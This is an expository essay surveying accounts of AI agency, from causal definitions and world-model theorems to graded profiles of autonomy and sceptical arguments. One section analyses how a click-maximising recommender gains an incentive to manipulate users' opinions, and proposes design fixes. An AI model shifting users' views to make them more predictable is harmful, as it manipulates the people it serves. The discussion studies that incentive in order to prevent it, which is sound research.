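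Finally, the score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and so end up in different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict a system well only because what it rewards happens to coincide with the system's real goal. If the cheese in the corridor always lay under a lamp, a mouse that wanted light would get the same score for cheese as one that wanted cheese. Moving the lamp would distinguish the two mice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions, which an earlier causal definition of agents relies on, could separate true goals from spurious ones.

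## Agency as sensitivity to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition is based on experiments that change a system's surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes too. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe.

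The rock is a problem for methods that consider only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues argue that the test proposed by Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the rock's behaviour fits the goal of blocking the pipe so well. They add that the test is of little use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because mentioning a goal can't shorten the choice's already very short description. Their own definition still applies, because a system with only two options can switch from one to the other.

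### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it.

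A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can move right and find the cheese there (probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it can slip left and find the cheese there (probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Choosing right therefore succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 30% for choosing left.

A mouse that always turns right out of habit also gets the cheese 70% of the time, so an observer can't tell it apart from a mouse that turns right to get cheese. If an experimenter sets *q* to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, so choosing right succeeds 30% of the time and choosing left 70%. A mouse that wants cheese and learns of the change will start to choose left, while the mouse with the habit will keep turning right. The experimenter could also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

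| Chance of moving as chosen (*p*) | Chance that cheese is on the right (*q*) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

In general, choosing right succeeds with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is more than one half when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. In the last row of the table, a mouse that chooses right usually slips left, where the cheese usually is.

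Even a mouse that wants cheese won't respond to every change. If the experimenter lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right succeeds only 55% of the time but is still the better choice. An experimenter who saw no response would need to try larger changes before concluding that the mouse was not an agent.

### Changing a value and changing how a variable works

The mouse can adapt only to changes it can find out about. Suppose the cheese has usually been on the right over many trials, and the experimenter secretly puts it on the left for one trial. The mouse goes right and probably misses the cheese. This is not evidence against its agency, because it had no way of knowing the cheese had moved. If the experimenter instead sets *q* to 0.1 for every trial from now on, the mouse can learn from experience and change its policy.

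Kenton and colleagues represent this difference by pairing every ordinary variable in a causal graph with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on whatever directly affects it. The ordinary variables in the example are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, *p* and *q*, in that order. Moving the cheese once changes the value of an ordinary variable, while changing *q* is an intervention on a mechanism variable.

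The ordinary arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. But the arrows between the mechanism variables run from *p* and *q* to the policy, because the mouse's policy depends on what its choices lead to. The mouse learns about *p* and *q* from earlier trials, so nothing travels backward in time. The rock has no arrow of this kind, because changing the width of the pipe doesn't change the size of the rock.

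### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

An observer often has a list of variables but doesn't know which of them, if any, are an agent's decisions or goals. Kenton and colleagues give two algorithms for working this out. The first draws the arrows and tests them, and the second uses the results to identify agents. Together they amount to the following steps.

1. Choose two variables, A and B. Hold every other variable fixed, vary A, and draw an arrow from A to B if B changes. Do this for every pair in both directions, including the mechanism variables.
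2. For each arrow from A's mechanism to B's mechanism, stop A from affecting anything else. Check whether B's mechanism still responds to changes in A's mechanism.
3. Restore A's effects and stop B from affecting anything else. Check whether B's mechanism now ignores changes in A's mechanism.
4. If the answer to both checks is yes, label A a utility and B a decision.
5. Assign decisions and utilities that such arrows connect to the same agent.

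In the mouse example, the policy responds to *q*. Getting the cheese doesn't affect any other variable in the graph, so step 2 changes nothing and the mouse still responds to *q*. For step 3, the experimenter could put the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice. If the mouse knew this, it would have no reason to respond to *q*. Getting the cheese is therefore a utility, and the mouse's choice is a decision.

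The policy also responds to *p*, but the arrow from *p* to the policy fails at step 2. If the experimenter handed out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was, because its position matters only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms identify every decision and utility correctly under certain assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change in a mechanism and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism in any way. Separate agents must also have separate utilities. If a person and a helper robot share a single utility, the algorithms treat them as one agent. Real mice and AI systems don't respond optimally. The algorithms can still detect their decisions under weaker conditions, but they may then also label other variables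 as decisions.

### Thermostats and trained policies

The definition has an awkward consequence for thermostats. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, which makes the room colder. The thermostat never adapts, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

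Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a training procedure adjusts it to earn more reward. Once training ends, the policy is usually frozen. If its actions later have different effects, it carries on as before, although retraining would produce a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. Orseau and colleagues considered AlphaGo's policy network a clear case of an agent. But if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still play for more territory, so it would not be an agent by itself under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

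Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A reader of *Discovering agents*, the forum post announcing their paper, asked about spinal reflexes. A co-author replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its from its designers. The co-author suggested calling systems that can adapt by themselves "proper agents". Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

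Another reader objected that people usually think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to call a thermostat combined with the history of its design an agent. The distinction matters in practice to a company that runs an AI system. Knowing that the training process was an agent helps explain why the system behaves as it does, but to predict what the system will do when its circumstances change, the company needs to know whether the system can adapt without retraining. The result also makes it harder to decide which entity the law should recognise as the agent.

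### Language-model agents and changes they read about

A language model can read about changes in the world even after its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed, which usually happens before release. It may therefore be more of an agent by itself than a thermostat is. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. Dennett distinguished agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and, at the highest level, by learning from others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think language models probably belong in the highest group.

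Kenton and colleagues don't discuss language-model agents, so we have to infer from their definition whether such systems qualify. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room on a website with two buttons, "Confirm", which books the room, and "Hold", which reserves it for a day. The agent presses "Confirm". The user then gives it the same task, along with a notice from the website that a fault has swapped what the two buttons do. If the agent now presses "Hold", it has adapted to a change in the consequences of its actions, as the definition seems to require, even though nobody has altered its weights.

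One could object that the agent itself hasn't changed, because a single fixed rule maps everything it reads, including the notice, to what it does. A thermostat with a switch marked "heater now cools" would adapt in the same sense. List's reply to the objection that an AI system only executes an algorithm applies here too, since people may also learn according to fixed laws. The important difference from the thermostat is that its designer has to anticipate each change and provide a switch for it, whereas a capable language model can respond to many changes that nobody anticipated.

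In *Discovering agents*, Kenton and colleagues illustrate mechanisms with a mouse that changes its policy only between trials. Roman Leventov, commenting on the paper, pointed out that people can change a policy in response to a single event. A language-model agent that reads an error message and abandons its plan halfway through a task does something similar, so it is unclear whether the error message is an ordinary observation or a change in a mechanism.

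A fair test would also have to separate sensitivity to consequences from obedience. If the notice told the agent to press "Hold", pressing it would show only that the agent follows instructions, so the notice should describe what the buttons do without saying which to press. The researcher could then run a version of step 3 by telling the agent that the hotel has already booked the room and that neither button will affect the booking. An agent that chose buttons only for their effect on the booking would have no reason to respond to the swap. Even an agent that passed might adapt only to changes it was told about, and not to changes it had to discover.

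### Why adapting well requires a model of the world

To respond correctly to the notice, the agent needs some information about how buttons, bookings and payments are related. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If a system can act well under a large enough range of changes, given a description of each change and no retraining, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They mean that someone could work out what affects what, and how strongly, from the system's policy alone.

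A simplified example shows how the proof works. A forecaster scores a point for each day on which it correctly guesses "rain" or "dry". The researcher doesn't know how often it rains. The researcher tells the forecaster that a machine will make it rain on a certain fraction of days, chosen at random, and gradually raises this fraction. A perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" when the total chance of rain passes one half. Suppose it switches when the machine is making it rain on 37.5% of days. If *r* is the natural chance of rain, then 0.375 + 0.625*r* = 0.5, so *r* is 0.2. The researcher has learned from the guesses alone that it naturally rains on 20% of days.

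Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of variables, including ones the system can't observe. If the system always makes the best choice, the researcher can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, apart from a few finely balanced cases. If its choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after changes of this kind.

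"Robust agents learn causal world models" gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She has to judge each patient's risk without first making random decisions to see what happens. To do this well under many such changes, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The paper's theorem implies that any medical AI that can match her must know this too.

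The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as judging risk. It doesn't cover the mouse on ice, whose choice affects where it ends up, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for systems that do affect their environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the system can observe all of them and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules stay the same. The system receives goals made up of several subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charger. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

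Suppose a researcher tells a robot mouse on the ice to choose right from the middle square 100 times, and to aim to land on the right either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action has to show which aim it has chosen. If *r* is small, a good robot aims for "more than *r*". If the probability *p* that the robot moves the way it chose is 0.75, a perfect robot will switch to "at most *r*" when the researcher raises *r* to 75. The researcher can therefore estimate *p* from the switch without seeing the ice. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be.

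Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a transition with probability *P* is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If a probability is 0.75, an evaluator can estimate it to within about 0.06 from a system with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 subgoals, and to within about 0.02 if the goals have up to 1,001 subgoals. Even if the system achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,001 subgoals, the evaluator can estimate the probability to within about 0.06.

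The result doesn't apply to systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect system of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities, because choosing the action most likely to work doesn't require estimating how likely it is to work.

Real systems may do well on most goals and fail completely on others, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their trained agents failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that act partly at random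 and to environments that systems can observe only in part. When the environment is fully observed, the result for partly random systems requires a failure rate below one half.

These theorems connect sensitivity to consequences with something like belief, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses the model to plan. Having a world model also doesn't make a system an agent, since a weather simulation has one but pursues no goals. If a system does use its model to guide its actions, it has states that function to represent how things are, which is enough for belief on the first of the two views that Long and colleagues describe. The theorems don't show whether having such states feels like anything.

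### Which variables a system has an incentive to control

Once an observer has identified the decisions and utilities, they can draw a causal influence diagram. By convention, decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds and all other variables are circles. An arrow into a decision means that the system knows the value of that variable when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use these diagrams to find which variables a system might try to influence.

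One example is a content recommender whose objective is to get clicks. It has a model of a user's opinions and chooses which posts to show. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect whether the user clicks. The designers want the recommender to match posts to the user's interests without manipulating the user into clicking more predictably.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between benefiting from control of a variable and being able to control it. The recommender might get more clicks if it could choose the opinions the user started with, so those opinions have "value of control", but nothing it shows the user can change them. It can change the user's later opinions, and may gain clicks by doing so. Everitt and colleagues call this an "instrumental control incentive". To define it, they imagine that the system could choose its effect on one variable separately from all its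 other effects. The system has the incentive if that choice would change its expected utility.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from posts to changed opinions to clicks. If the posts also made users sleep less, and sleep had no effect on clicks, the recommender would affect sleep without an incentive to do so. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether one exists, and how strong it is, depends on the probabilities and utilities in the model.

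For example, suppose users click on calm posts 50% of the time and on provocative posts 40% of the time at first, but 70% once the provocative posts have changed their opinions. A recommender that maximises clicks will show provocative posts. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The calm posts then score 50% and the provocative ones 40%, so the recommender shows calm posts. In the new diagram, no path runs from the user's changed opinions to the utility.

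This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts offered one at a time. Kenton and colleagues show that one can't tell from the diagram alone whether the designers have done this. Suppose the designers trained the model on past users whose opinions provocative posts had already changed. It will predict that users click on provocative posts 70% of the time, and the recommender will show them again. If those posts had never changed anyone's opinions, the model would have predicted 40% and the recommender would have shown calm posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts influence people, though no path in the diagram shows this.

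The missing connection is between mechanisms, since how users react to posts affects how the model predicts clicks, which in turn affects the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an ordinary causal influence diagram is a reliable guide to incentives only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires knowing how the variables affect one another and has difficulty with causal relationships that change over time.

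### Choosing variables and running experiments

All of these methods require someone to choose the variables first, and that choice can change the result. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The three variables are the blueprint, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If an observer includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the observer keeps the blueprint but leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues don't consider these results contradictory, because each describes the same design process using different variables. But an auditor who reported that an AI system contained a decision would also need to report which variables the diagram included.

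One reader of *Discovering agents* objected that the observer must also decide what counts as a policy before dividing the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. The author replied that repeated trials offer a natural division. The ordinary variables take new values in each trial, while the mechanisms describe how those values arise across trials. This works well for a mouse in a laboratory, but less well for an AI agent that carries out a long, unusual task only once.

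The experiments can also require a very large number of trials. With five ordinary variables and five mechanisms, there are 90 ordered pairs to test. Even if each variable had only two possible values, the other eight could be set in 256 ways, so step 1 could require up to 23,040 comparisons, each based on many trials. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually need further assumptions. A company could run many such trials in a software simulation, but it could hardly keep changing what its refund button does for real customers. The author who replied to readers accepted that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but saw the definition as valuable mainly because the experiment is possible in principle, which helps people reason clearly about agency even when they can't carry it out.

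Finally, the definition gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a score. A thermostat with one switch for one kind of fault and a person who can adapt to thousands of unfamiliar situations might both count as agents. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many changes in its environment it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on.

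## Agency as a profile of several capacities

Some philosophers and AI researchers describe a system's agency as a profile, with a separate grade for each of several capacities, rather than as a yes-or-no matter or a single quantity. They grade the capacities separately because a system that adapts to many changes may pursue only one goal, and one that takes on many goals may adapt slowly.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

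Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. None of these criteria requires free will, feelings or other mental states, so animals, organisations and software can all qualify. Floridi and Sanders treat responsibility as a separate matter.

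Whether a system meets the criteria depends on which of its features an observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call this choice the level of abstraction and define it in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) as a finite set of "observables". An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values and a statement of what it represents. For a traffic light in Rome, the values might be red, amber and green. An observer in Oxford needs a fourth value, because red and amber also light up together there.

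A poor choice of observables can hide what a system is doing. In one of their examples, someone watches a game of chess but can see only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen by chance, so the game looks almost random. An observer who can also see the rows can follow the whole game.

The same applies to agency. Suppose a program learns tic-tac-toe by adjusting some stored numbers after each game. Someone who records only its moves sees it respond differently to the same position as it improves, so at that level it is adaptable. A programmer who also records the stored numbers finds a fixed procedure for updating them, so at that level the program isn't adaptable. One objection to treating a language-model agent as adaptive was that a single fixed rule maps everything it reads to what it does. On Floridi and Sanders'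 approach, it can be correct to describe the agent both as following a fixed rule and as adapting, as long as each description specifies its observables.

The criteria are stricter about thermostats than Dennett's. If the observables are the room temperature and the heater, a thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. But Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) point out in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the criteria don't mention goals. The criteria may also count too many things as agents. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three and still aren't agents. Floridi has more recently described language models such as ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. In response, van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, proposes reserving the word for systems that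 things can be "up to".

### From four characteristics to five dimensions

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) describe four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but decline to say where agency begins. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built or trained to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

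Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. With a more agentic system, the user only has to provide the topic, and may no longer be able to specify which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They set consciousness aside and insist that humans remain responsible. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts the same four characteristics rather than choosing among rival definitions.

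Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues argue that these robots lack agency because they stay in the factory and affect only the product they are making. This seems too strong, since these robots act directly on the world and work towards a fixed objective. If engineers have programmed every movement, the robot mainly lacks underspecification.

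Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five dimensions of agency, the first of which is goal-directedness. A minimally goal-directed system, as judged from Dennett's intentional stance, seeks out or maintains some state in many different situations. Bacteria qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps returning to. A more goal-directed system works out what each action would lead to and how valuable that outcome is, rather than repeating actions that have been rewarded. Psychologists can test animals for this by making a reward unattractive after training. An animal that acts out of habit, such as a mouse that always turns right, will keep working for the reward.

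Autonomy, the second dimension, includes the ability to start acting without being activated by someone else. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, whereas some video-game characters act continuously. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without human help. Dung notes that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has little efficacy but can score highly on the other dimensions. To plan, a system must have learned that an outcome can be worth pursuing for what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning can teach this because it trains a system to maximize its total reward over time, not only its next reward.

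The fifth dimension is intentionality, or acting for reasons. Dung considers it enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. The beliefs must combine flexibly with different goals and change in response to evidence. Suppose a booking agent chooses the cheapest flight. To act for a reason in this sense, it would have to represent the low price as a reason for its choice, and be able to conclude on reflection that price shouldn't matter so much. Dung assumes that none of this requires experience, but acknowledges that this is controversial and that high degrees of agency may be impossible without experience.

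All the other dimensions require a minimal degree of goal-directedness. A robot that picks its movements at random starts its own movements and affects its surroundings, but Dung denies that it is an agent, because its movements have no purpose. The remaining four dimensions are independent in principle, so a system could score highly on any of them and poorly on the rest.

### Grades for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

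In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and choose autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality as their dimensions of agency. They grade each from 0 to 5.

Their autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for driverless cars. At 0, a system can do only what the people directing it dictate. At 3, it does most tasks independently but relies on them for critical decisions, and at 5 it does everything without oversight. A system with no goal scores 0 for goal complexity and isn't an agent. A system at 1 pursues a single goal directly, one at 4 balances many subgoals, and one at 5 can also generate its own goals without limit. Generality rises from one specific task at 1 to every human cognitive task at 5.

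Efficacy combines two judgements. The first is whether a system's impact on its environment is constrained (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3). The second is whether that environment is simulated (1), mediated (2) or physical (3), where "mediated" means that the system affects the outside world only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the results as a grid, which amounts to a simple formula:

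efficacy = impact + environment − 1.

A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment.

The four accounts overlap as follows.

| Capacity | Floridi and Sanders | Chan and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without human direction | Autonomy | Directness of impact | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Choosing the means to a goal | Left out | Underspecification | No separate dimension | Part of autonomy |
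| Affecting the world | Partly, as interactivity | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Efficacy |
| Pursuing goals | Left out | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Planning | Left out | Long-term planning | Planning | Part of goal complexity |
| Learning or changing one's own rules | Adaptability | Left out | Part of autonomy | No separate dimension |
| Acting for reasons | Left out | Left out | Intentionality | Left out |
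| Handling many kinds of task | Left out | Left out | Left out | Generality |

The three more recent accounts agree on goals, planning and effects on the world. Autonomy appears in three of the four columns, but with different meanings. A coding agent that waits for a request and then works alone for two hours lacks even minimal autonomy in Dung's sense, because it didn't start on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give it at least a middling grade, because nobody directs its steps. Calling a system "highly autonomous" is therefore ambiguous unless the assessor specifies which meaning they intend.

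### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems: AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, a Waymo driverless taxi, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model) with access to tools. The table below uses their AlphaGo grades for the chess program and their Claude 3.5 Sonnet grades for the coding agent. They didn't discuss the thermostat or the content recommender, so the grades for those two come from applying their definitions.

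| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1: it does one task by itself, at a temperature a person sets | 3: its impact is small, but its environment is physical | 1: it pursues one goal directly | 1: it does one task |
| Content recommender | 4: it chooses posts without approval, and staff step in if it misbehaves | 3: it can have lasting effects, but only through its users | 2: it pursues one goal, long-term engagement, through a series of posts | 1: it does one task |
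| Chess program | 3: it chooses its moves, but people start and end games and fix technical problems | 1: it affects only the game and can't change the rules | 2: it pursues one goal through a long series of moves | 1: it plays one game |
| Coding agent | 3: it carries out long series of actions without direct supervision | 3: it works mainly through people but can also operate other software | 4: it coordinates several objectives | 3: it handles language, analysis and computer use |

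Several of these grades are debatable. A thermostat needs no oversight for anything it does, so it could arguably get 5 for autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the outcome of games, but its dominance of that simulated environment might suggest comprehensive impact and a grade of 3. A recommender that sought only the next click would get 1 for goal complexity. However, Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning by 2023, and that researchers increasingly use this method to optimise long-term engagement.

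The coding agent's grades are probably too low for the best present-day systems. When a user leaves such an agent to work unattended on a separate copy of a program and checks only the result, its autonomy is closer to a 4. Its range of tasks might also justify a 4 for generality. Efficacy is harder to judge because some actions don't clearly fit any of the three kinds of environment. For example, an agent can delete a company's database without a human intermediary, but a database isn't a tangible object.

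These profiles describe a deployed system, not just the underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools, memory or better reasoning can change a system's profile, and so can releasing it to hundreds of millions of people. A chatbot and a coding agent built on the same model can therefore have quite different grades, and a company that gives its chatbot access to customers' accounts would have to grade it again.

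### Why not add up the grades?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 grades of 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. These add up to 10, the same total as the recommender's. But the recommender does one task all day without anyone's approval, while ChatGPT-3.5 could do many tasks but acted only when a user wrote to it. Someone who knew only the total couldn't tell whether to worry about unsupervised decisions or unexpected uses.

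Different weights would break the tie without settling which system is more of an agent. Doubling the weight of autonomy puts the recommender ahead by 14 to 12, and doubling the weight of generality puts ChatGPT-3.5 ahead by 13 to 11. The best argument for keeping the dimensions separate is that the grades are only rankings. The step from 1 to 2 in autonomy needn't equal the step from 1 to 2 in generality, so it isn't clear what their sum would measure.

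Some comparisons are still possible. Dung suggests that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the coding agent in the table has more agency than both the chess program and the thermostat. The rule doesn't rank the thermostat against the chess program, because the thermostat has more efficacy and the chess program has more autonomy. It also doesn't rank the coding agent against the recommender, unless the coding agent's autonomy score rises to 4.

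The argument against totals also applies to efficacy, which is itself a total. The thermostat, the recommender and the coding agent all get 3, although the thermostat warms a room and the recommender may influence the opinions of millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard these grades as rough guides and say that assessors might also need to consider speed, scale and reversibility. They also suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", a system's capacity to influence what it will later sense. That could produce odd results for simple devices, since a thermostat senses only the room temperature and has a good deal of control over it.

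A system's ability on a single dimension can also vary between situations. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency comes in kinds as well as degrees. A self-driving car may make good decisions on a highway and worse ones in a busy city centre, and it may respond poorly to social norms anywhere. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the sidewalk to let an ambulance pass, while pedestrians in San Francisco might be alarmed. Symons and Abumusab think insisting on one threshold for agency makes accidents harder to assess, because investigators need to separate the car's decisions from the driver's even if the car falls short of human agency.

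### Why these capacities?

A list of dimensions doesn't explain why those dimensions matter and others don't. This problem shows in the comparison table, where acting for reasons and generality each appear in only one account. Wissuchek and Zschech drew 21 characteristics of agentic AI from twelve overview papers, then reduced them to ten dimensions and finally to eight. One could also object that generality belongs to intelligence rather than agency. A program that pursued a single goal with great persistence and skill would seem highly agentic, even if it could do nothing else.

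The usual reply is that the choice depends on the purpose. Floridi and Sanders compare it to describing wine. A taster needs to know about acidity and tannin, a buyer about price and supplier, and a cellar manager about how long the wine will keep. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help govern AI systems. Generality matters for governance because a system that works in many fields can cause problems in many fields. A philosopher who wants to know whether a system could deserve blame will find Dung's fifth dimension more useful.

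This reply is partly convincing, because people can check whether a profile serves its purpose. Regulators could find out, for instance, whether systems with higher efficacy grades cause more serious accidents. But a profile's usefulness may not show what agency is. Dung accepts that one can read the five dimensions either as an account of the nature of agency or simply as a useful tool, and defends them in a way meant to work on both readings.

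That defence assumes that artificial systems can in principle be agents. Dung justifies this by arguing that an account which ruled it out could not describe how AI systems differ in agency. This gives a researcher who wants to compare AI systems a good reason to adopt the assumption, but little reason to think it is true. Someone who believes that only living things can act could accept every grade in the table as a measurement of a sophisticated tool.

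## The case that deployed AI systems are not agents

Sceptics give several reasons for denying that today's AI systems are agents. They argue that only living things can act, that an AI system's goals really belong to its makers, that it can't direct itself, and that impressive behaviour reveals too little about the processes behind it. Each argument has to be assessed separately, because a good reply to one may not answer the others.

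### Borrowed goals

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes software that monitors its users' mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that no programmer listed, and when the evidence is unclear it overestimates the risk of self-harm. It errs in this direction because its designers wanted people to seek help, and the workings of the software alone don't explain this. Popa concludes that the software may behave as if it follows a goal, but that the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved it. The software can set subgoals, but these serve the goal people gave it.

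Popa still attributes "minimal agency" to the more advanced AI systems. A minimal agent is distinguishable from its surroundings, does something by itself, and does it according to a goal or norm. It doesn't need mental representations. Adult humans have a more advanced kind of agency because they pursue goals of their own. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that an AI system's agency depends on people, but not that the system has no agency.

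A system and its makers can both have agency. A courier who delivers a parcel is carrying out the sender's goal, but the courier still chooses the route. Similarly, the designers' aims explain why the mental health software is cautious, while what it has learned about one user explains why it warned that user tonight. Popa borrows a comparison from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in which a highway engineer blames an accident on the state of the road, a police officer blames the reckless driver, and both can be right.

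A sceptic may reply that the courier took on the sender's goal for a further reason, such as earning a living, whereas the software has no such reason. The two sides then disagree about what makes a goal one's own.

### Goals from evolution and upbringing

Where a goal came from can't settle whether a system is an agent. Natural selection gave animals their drives to eat and reproduce, and parents and teachers shape much of what people want. A wolf didn't borrow its goals from anyone, since evolution has no purposes. But breeders selected a sheepdog's ancestors for herding and a farmer trained it, all for human purposes, and a sheepdog that circles a flock is surely acting.

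A better answer is about what sustains the goal now. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms have goals of their own because they manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble into working parts such as the membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which maintains the conditions the other processes need. The cell's basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep going. The same is true of the sheepdog, whatever the farmer taught it. A program doesn't make or repair the computer it runs on, and people supply its instructions, objectives and data. Jaeger concludes that algorithms are tools for agents and can't be agents themselves.

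Jaeger and Popa would probably disagree about a bacterium that scientists built from scratch to clean up oil. Popa argues that the goals of synthetic organisms belong to the research project, even if the organisms can reproduce. Jaeger would presumably consider the bacterium an agent because it would maintain itself.

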